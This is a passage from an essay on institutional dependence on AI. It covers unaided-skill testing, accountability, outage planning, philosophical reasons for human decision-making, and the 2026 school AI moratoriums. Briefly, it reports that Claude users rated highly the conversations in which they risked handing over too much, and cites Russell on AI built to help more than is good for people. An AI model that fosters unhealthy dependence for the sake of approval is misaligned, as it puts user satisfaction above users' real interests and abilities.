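Šucha used to run the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and founded an online platform about human agency and AI, according to Social Europe. He proposes a "dependency index", which would track the gap between how well an organisation's people perform with AI and without it.

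The gap can be misleading by itself. The auditors described earlier catch 80 of 100 errors unaided and 90 with a tool. If a better tool raises the second figure to 97, the gap grows from 10 to 17, although nobody has lost any skill. If the auditors' skills decline and the figures fall to 65 and 75, the gap is still 10. An organisation should therefore report both figures and pay most attention to the unaided one.

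Šucha also wants a deliberate boundary between tasks that AI may take over and judgement that it must never "quietly replace". In science advice, he would let AI screen sources but not draft the options for a minister. But screening also affects the adviser's judgement, because she can't weigh a study that the tool has screened out. She could read a random sample of the rejected studies to see what she is missing. The boundary also needs regular review, or an organisation could be reserving tasks for people that AI does better and that nobody needs to practise.

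### Naming who is responsible

If each decision carries an official's name, a claimant knows whom to ask about it. Being named may also make the official check more carefully, but only if she has the time and authority to reject the tool's answer. The record should therefore name the manager who set her workload as well.

An organisation should also make someone responsible for its ability to judge, since Šucha warns that managers' targets leave this ability out. A ministry could give that job to a senior official, who would report the results of unaided tests alongside the budget.

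### Preparing for an outage or a new supplier

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,140 new claims a day and can decide 1,200 a day with AI but only 300 without it. A five-day AI outage would leave a backlog of 4,200 claims. Once the AI was working again, the office could reduce the backlog by only 60 claims a day, so clearing it would take 70 working days.

The office could plan for this by deciding which claims to handle first and arranging to pay existing claimants their previous amount until an officer can review their case. It should test the plan by switching the tool off for a day, preferably a quiet one, to see whether staff can still find the forms and remember the rules.

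Changing supplier also takes preparation. An organisation can keep its records in a format that other software can read, and insist on a contract that lets it take its data when it leaves. It can also keep a few hundred old cases with agreed answers and test rival models on them. It can use the same cases to check whether an update has made its current model worse. But a second supplier costs money, and its model may make the same mistakes, so having one mainly protects against losing the first.

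### Where each institution might start

| Organisation | Where to start | Why it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Judges note their decision and reasons before seeing an AI draft | The parties are owed the judge's own reasons, and no later result shows whether she was right | The notes must stay private, or a government could use them to put pressure on judges |
| Hospital | Drills and unaided practice on old cases | Doctors can quickly compare their answers with what happened to the patient | Patients shouldn't lose a useful tool so that doctors can practise |
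| Newsroom | Drills with invented quotations and sources | An editor can check each one against the original | Someone must remove every planted error before publication |
| Government office | Officials decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation | Claimants seldom report mistakes, so the office has to look for them | Officials need lighter workloads |

Courts may be able to teach judges to decide before consulting AI, since targeted training seems to have moved Pakistani judges towards doing so. Courts should run any drills with planted errors themselves, because a justice ministry that chose the errors could learn how particular judges think.

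Newsrooms have an extra reason to make sure they can change AI suppliers, because they report on the companies that sell them AI. A newspaper with three reporters can hardly afford two suppliers or its own set of drills, but several newspapers could share the test material. A benefits office needs a tested plan for outages more than a newspaper does, because its claimants can't go elsewhere.

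## Why keep people deciding, and what would a culture that values autonomy ask of us?

Practice days, drills and second suppliers cost money, and an organisation might reasonably stop paying for them if an AI tool made better decisions than its staff. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. We may already have reached it for a few narrow tasks, such as checking photographs of diabetic patients' eyes.

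Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 disability claims. Its officials would decide 80 of them wrongly on their own, and the AI would decide 10 wrongly. If an official reviews every AI decision and has the final say, she corrects five mistakes but also changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 25 errors. That is 15 more people with wrong decisions than if the office had relied on the AI alone, and some of them could lose their homes. These figures are invented, but an argument for keeping people in charge should hold even in a case like this.

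There are still four main reasons to keep people in charge. People can notice when the AI fails, and they can answer to those affected by a decision. Self-government requires the public to take part. And using one's own judgement may be part of a good life.

### A check on failure

Somebody has to notice if an update makes the AI worse, but officials don't have to review every claim to do that. They could decide 50 of the 1,000 claims without seeing the AI's answers, and the office could count how often they disagreed with it. If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about four claims at the error rates above, and on about 12 if a faulty update raised the AI's error rate to 20%. So even people who are much worse than the AI at the job can reveal a sudden, large rise in its error rate.

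They are far less useful for detecting a gradual decline. If the AI's error rate tripled to 3%, the expected number of disagreements would rise only from about four to about five, although 20 more people in every 1,000 would get the wrong decision. As AI improves, a larger share of the disagreements comes from the officials' own mistakes, so this reason weakens. Other AI models could do some of the checking, though they may share the first one's faults. Even at its strongest, this reason justifies keeping some people practised at deciding claims, but not giving a person the final say on every claim.

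### Someone who answers for the decision

A claimant who loses her benefit may want someone to explain why, listen to her reply and change the decision if she is right. An AI might explain the decision more clearly than a tired official would. But it can't lose its job or its licence over a bad decision, and it has no authority to promise her that the office will do better.

But the person who answers for a decision needn't be the one who made it. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never saw. The office could let the AI decide and give every claimant the right to appeal to a named official who can overturn the result. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 claimants appeal, and the AI decided six of their cases wrongly. If the official reviews these cases as well as she reviewed the others, she corrects three of the six mistakes and wrongly changes about one of the 34 correct decisions. That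 leaves about eight errors, fewer than the AI made by itself.

In this example, claimants get a person who answers for the decision, without any loss of accuracy. That depends on the official not giving in to whoever complains most forcefully, and on claimants knowing they have something to contest. Many don't know. With better AI, fewer people would need her, but they would have as strong a claim to an answer as before. Courts are a harder case because the parties are entitled to the judge's own reasons, and a judge who merely defended an AI's ruling would be answering for it without having judged the case.

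### Taking part in government

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a perfectly good despot who knew everything that happened in the country. He objected that one person of "superhuman mental activity" would manage the affairs of "a mentally passive people". The people would have no reason to think about public questions and would gradually lose the ability to. A very capable AI could have the same effect without a despot. Krook adds that citizens who have given up their autonomy can't vote freely, even if they still go to the polls.

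Minow (2026), a Harvard law professor, argues in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* that AI and autocracy both make people passive and deferential. The comparison has limits, since an autocrat can imprison people who disobey, whereas most people can close a chatbot. But she quotes the historian Timothy Snyder, who wrote that most of an authoritarian's power is "freely given", and this part of the comparison fits AI rather well.

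Self-government is a weak reason for keeping the benefits official in charge of individual claims. She is an employee carrying out a policy, and claimants govern themselves no more when she decides than when software does. Self-government is a much better reason for keeping people on juries, councils and school boards. It also applies to choices that somebody has to make before the office can call any decision an error, such as whether it is worse to refuse a disabled person or to pay someone who could work, and how much worse. AI can estimate how many of each mistake a rule would cause, but voters and their representatives have to decide how much each one matters. More accurate AI doesn't change that, though it could help by explaining a 300-page budget to people who wouldn't otherwise read it.

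### Judgement as part of a good life

Mill gave a more personal reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people develop judgement, like muscles, by using it, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs no ability except imitation. He imagined machines that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases. He thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are like as well as what they get done.

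The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory gives this some support. It holds that people flourish when they feel that their actions are their own. The theory doesn't require people to do everything alone. Someone who gladly leaves her tax return to an accountant has lost no autonomy in this sense, and the same could be true of someone who leaves it to AI.

People can also be wrong about having made a decision themselves. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which people chose the face they found most attractive. The researchers then handed them a different one. Most people didn't notice, and explained a choice they had never made. Staff would probably still feel in charge if their office only had them press a button after the AI had decided.

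This reason fails for the disability claims, because the official's fulfilment can't justify 15 more wrong decisions about other people's lives. It is far stronger when people decide about themselves, as when a patient chooses between two operations. People can also enjoy using their judgement where machines are better, as long as their mistakes don't harm anyone else. Millions still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Better AI doesn't weaken this reason, and may make it more pressing if adults now use much of their judgement at work and AI takes over that work.

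### Which decisions people want humans to make

The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI in December 2022. Its report *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. In the same survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening.

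Many people therefore seem to accept AI as a tool but still want a person to make the final decision, even where they expect the AI to be more even-handed. This fits the wish for someone who can be held accountable. But the survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed since. It also didn't ask people to choose between an AI that gets 10 decisions wrong and a person who gets 80 wrong.

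People may also want quite little from a human, since even a cursory human review reassured them in the fairness experiments. And they don't always act as their survey answers suggest. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over too much, which fits Krook's worry that people give up liberty too eagerly for convenience. Surveys can help an office decide where to offer a human, but they can't show where having one is worth the extra errors.

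### Russell's cultural remedy

Better machines may not help people who want to stay in charge but find it tiring. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) fears that people could become passengers on an endless cruise run by machines. More than 100 billion people have lived so far, and he estimates that they have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Civilisation could continue only if each generation learned how to run it, but that incentive disappears once machines can run it instead.

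Part of the answer could be technical. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. But people choose how to design the machines. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expects we may find effort tiring and build AI that helps a little more than is good for us. He therefore concludes in the book that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". He wants a movement that makes people value autonomy and ability over dependency, and compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta.

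Russell calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a region has 100 radiologists, and each spends $2,000 worth of time a year keeping up her unaided skills. This prevents an average of $5,000 worth of harm to patients from AI failures per radiologist each year. Since each radiologist bears the cost herself while the benefit goes to patients, she may well stop. If all 100 stop, the region is $300,000 a year worse off (100 × ($5,000 − $2,000)).

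A health service could solve this problem by paying for the radiologists' time, or a licensing body could require them to practise. Neither has to change what radiologists admire. So Russell's conclusion seems too strong for skills that an organisation can name and test. It is more convincing for habits that no rule can enforce, such as a student forming her own opinion before asking a chatbot for one.

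A culture might not keep up such habits for long once they stopped being useful. Russell points out in the interview that grades, honours and Nobel prizes all reward learning, and he thinks we reward it mostly because we have needed it. If so, our esteem for learning could fade quickly once we no longer need it. People still admire skill at chess even though machines have surpassed it, but chess is a game they play for pleasure. They may not go on admiring expertise in tax law once machines surpass that too.

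A cultural movement also needs a culture that people still shape. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-made content could eventually turn people into passive consumers of culture. A campaign for autonomy would then have to compete with material far better at holding attention. This is speculation about more powerful AI, but it suggests that schools and professions shouldn't wait to act until most people have lost the habit of deciding.

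The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks Russell has misidentified the main loss, because people could keep their knowledge and still stop engaging with the world and one another. He describes caring as a set of skills that people keep only by using them. One of these skills is turning a vague unease into words that others can act on. When women began to speak of "sexual harassment", for instance, the phrase helped them recognise and organise against something many had already experienced.

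A nurse who senses that something is wrong with a patient does this on a smaller scale when she works out what to write in the notes. If an AI writes them for her, she may never find out what bothered her. Rousse wants AI to help people find their own words instead of supplying them. He offers no test of whether AI damages these skills, and he accepts that caring isn't always good, since drug cartels care about their business too. His argument is most useful as a reason to test more than accuracy when checking what staff can do without AI.

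### Autonomy as something societies make

Cavalli, who studies technology and culture in Paris, begins with the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis. Castoriadis argued in 1975 that societies create their own norms and institutions through a shared imagination. Asked in a 1990 interview whether this left room for individual autonomy, he answered that being free of all outside influence is "a philosophical fantasy", and that autonomy is "an ongoing process".

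Cavalli develops this idea mainly by drawing on the biologist Francisco Varela, who described how living things maintain their own organisation through constant exchange with their surroundings. In this view, people are more or less autonomous at different times, depending partly on where they are. Cavalli observes that we are less inclined to sit down in a room without chairs. A screen influences an official in much the same way if it lets her accept the AI's answer with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it.

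He therefore wants to protect autonomy by redesigning people's surroundings, not only by telling them to be strong-minded. He would automate tasks that take little thought and give back to people the tasks that help them grow. Where AI might do far-reaching harm, he would put the burden of proof on whoever deploys it. This is more practical than Russell's appeal to Sparta. But if surroundings always shape people, as law books and colleagues shape a judge, we still need a way to tell which influences are acceptable.

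Castoriadis called a society autonomous if its members recognise that they made its rules and can change them, and heteronomous if they attribute the rules to gods, ancestors or nature. By that standard, the benefits office could let AI decide every claim and still belong to an autonomous society, provided citizens could find out what rules the AI applied and vote to change them. The office would fail the standard if officials told claimants that "the system" had refused them, as though nobody had chosen the system.

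### Norms for professions, schools, employers and the public

Professional bodies greatly influence what their members admire. A medical college or press association could honour people who catch a serious AI mistake, as well as those who publish new work. A ministry could promote an adviser because she knows why an earlier policy failed. But this recognition should reward good judgement, which includes knowing when to accept the tool's answer, because rewarding doctors for doing everything by hand would harm patients for the sake of professional pride.

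Valuing unaided skill can also discourage people from being open about using AI. Some British journalists already seem reluctant to tell co-workers that they use it, and the more an editor praises writing done without AI, the more reason they have to keep quiet. Employers could treat AI use like help from a colleague, which people normally acknowledge without embarrassment. A school could set some work to be done in class without AI and allow it for other work if pupils add a sentence or two about how they used it. Pupils would then have less to gain by lying.

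Staff also need permission to disagree with a tool, and a line in a handbook isn't enough when they can lose their licences for disagreeing, as they can under NarxCare. An employer could ask staff to explain briefly, in a sample of cases, why they accepted or rejected the advice, and treat wrongly accepting it as seriously as wrongly rejecting it. Otherwise, staff will learn which answer is safer for them. But employers shouldn't praise disagreement for its own sake, because the clinical officers in Kenya ignored a lot of good advice. Teachers could start early by giving pupils a mix of right and wrong AI answers and marking how well they defend or criticise them.

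For the public, the most important norm is probably a real option to reach a person. An office could publish how long that takes and how often the person changes the decision. If the person never changes one, either the AI is extraordinarily accurate or the person has no power to overrule it. People who choose this option shouldn't lose their place in the queue, and those who prefer to use an AI, perhaps outside office hours, should be free to. Taxpayers would have to pay somewhat more, and their willingness to do so is a fair test of how much they value the option.

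*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours AI that people use for specific problems over AI agents that decide on their behalf. It draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished tools that users control from tools that make them dependent. Asking whether staff can control a tool is sensible before buying it, but whether the tool is an agent doesn't settle the answer. An agent that books patients' transport may free a nurse for more demanding work, while a simple summariser can leave a judge unable to manage a long file without it.

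### The school limits in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted pupils' use of generative AI. Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. But by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

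New York's AI ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The Los Angeles limits apply for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*). New York still allows tightly controlled trials in high schools, and both districts still intend to teach pupils about AI (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*).

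| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Elementary and middle school | All |
| Main exception | Controlled high-school trials | Pupils' own devices |
| Earlier ban on ChatGPT | January 2023 | December 2022 |
| When the district began to soften | May 2023 | August 2023 |

The case for limiting AI use is stronger in schools than in any workplace. A patient needs a correct diagnosis, whoever makes it, but a twelve-year-old's essay on the Gold Rush matters only for what the child learns by writing it. If AI writes the essay, the child misses that learning and risks never-skilling, which means failing to develop a skill in the first place.

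The little evidence available points to a narrower limit than a complete ban. Cavalli calls the research on how technology affects children's long-term development inconclusive, but notes concerns that badly designed or misused AI could displace the effort through which they learn to think critically. The maths students mentioned earlier gained most from a language model's explanations when they had tried the problems first. This is a good reason to stop AI from writing pupils' essays, but a weaker reason to stop it from explaining problems they have already tried. Yet Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software now blocks all generative AI tools on Los Angeles pupils' school laptops and tablets.

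Pupils can still use a chatbot on their own phones and computers, so the ban may protect lessons more than homework, and it will most affect pupils without a device at home. These children may be better off if AI mainly does pupils' work for them, but if it explains fractions to a child whose parents can't, they will lose help that their classmates keep. The districts could learn which effect is larger by allowing an AI practice tool in randomly chosen schools and testing all pupils without AI at the end of the year.

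Los Angeles also made its decision in a way that fits badly with self-government. On 1 September, Dale (2026) explained in *How will LAUSD students use AI?* how readers could help decide the district's policy. Officials announced the block the same day, surprising parents and even the school board. The officials' caution is understandable, since the district's own AI platform, launched in 2024, had failed. A one-year pause while people discuss the rules is also easier to defend than a permanent ban. But education experts and students were divided over the restrictions, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026), and asking them first would have been a useful lesson in making rules together.

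### Is this paternalism, or a defence of expert privilege?

Russell admits that his remedy would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale", and suggests that superintelligent machines might help. Letting machines reshape what people want seems unlikely to make them more autonomous. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI which nudges whole populations towards their own good could lead to a soft totalitarianism. But it also warns that people without AI's help may be unable to act effectively in an increasingly complicated world.

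Cavalli says he does not want to tell people what to think or choose, only to prevent others from designing people's surroundings against them. But he also proposes that societies identify the abilities most worth protecting, and someone would have to decide which abilities those are.

The charge of paternalism is a serious objection to interfering in adults' private choices, but a weaker one to most of the norms above. A rule that surgeons must stay in practice, for example, protects patients, just as licensing does. When only the user's own skills are at stake, an AI could ask her once whether she wants to be given the answer or to learn how to find it, and then do as she asks. An AI that refused to tie shoelaces might be good for a five-year-old but would insult someone with arthritis.

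Professionals who charge for their judgement can benefit from calls to protect human judgement. A bar association might say that only a lawyer can understand a tenant's case, even when the tenant's only alternative to a chatbot is no advice. An outside body should therefore decide which tasks to reserve for professionals, and should ask for evidence that the public gains. Judges have long relied on clerks and doctors on nurses, so the independent expert was already partly a myth. Cavalli recalls the psychologist Carol Gilligan's criticism that the usual view of autonomy as independence from others reflects a male idea of the self and leaves out care and relationships.

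The burden would fall more heavily on some people than others. Cavalli notes that generative AI can help neurodivergent people regain agency, though it may also push them to conform. A dyslexic pupil who can explain an argument aloud but struggles to write it down may think more independently with AI than without it. A school that bans the tool for everyone would protect other pupils' autonomy but reduce hers. Exceptions for such pupils would help, but many other people whom AI serves better have no diagnosis. They may live far from a doctor or speak the official language badly. A right to reach a person is useful to them only if they can also choose to use AI instead.

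### Can anyone afford to hold back?

Suppose one law firm spends ten hours reviewing a contract by hand and another spends one hour with AI, with equally good results. Clients will go to the second firm. The first firm's lawyers will keep their skills, but the firm will eventually close, even if people admire human judgement. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, competition creates the same problem well beyond law firms.

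The objection is more serious for some institutions than for others. A tenant can't take her eviction case to a cheaper court, and a claimant can't apply to a rival benefits office. Courts and government offices can therefore afford to keep their staff in practice if their governments pay for it, although finance ministers will weigh the cost. Hospitals and newspapers often do have competitors. A licensing rule or an industry-wide agreement could impose the same cost on all of them, so that none loses out by keeping its staff's skills up. Such rules can also protect established firms from cheaper newcomers, which is another reason for an outside body to check that the public benefits.

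Armed forces are the least able to limit their reliance on AI, because no regulator can impose a rule on both sides of a war, and a slower decision may get soldiers killed. Even so, an army benefits from keeping people who can work without its software, because otherwise an enemy can defeat it by attacking the software.
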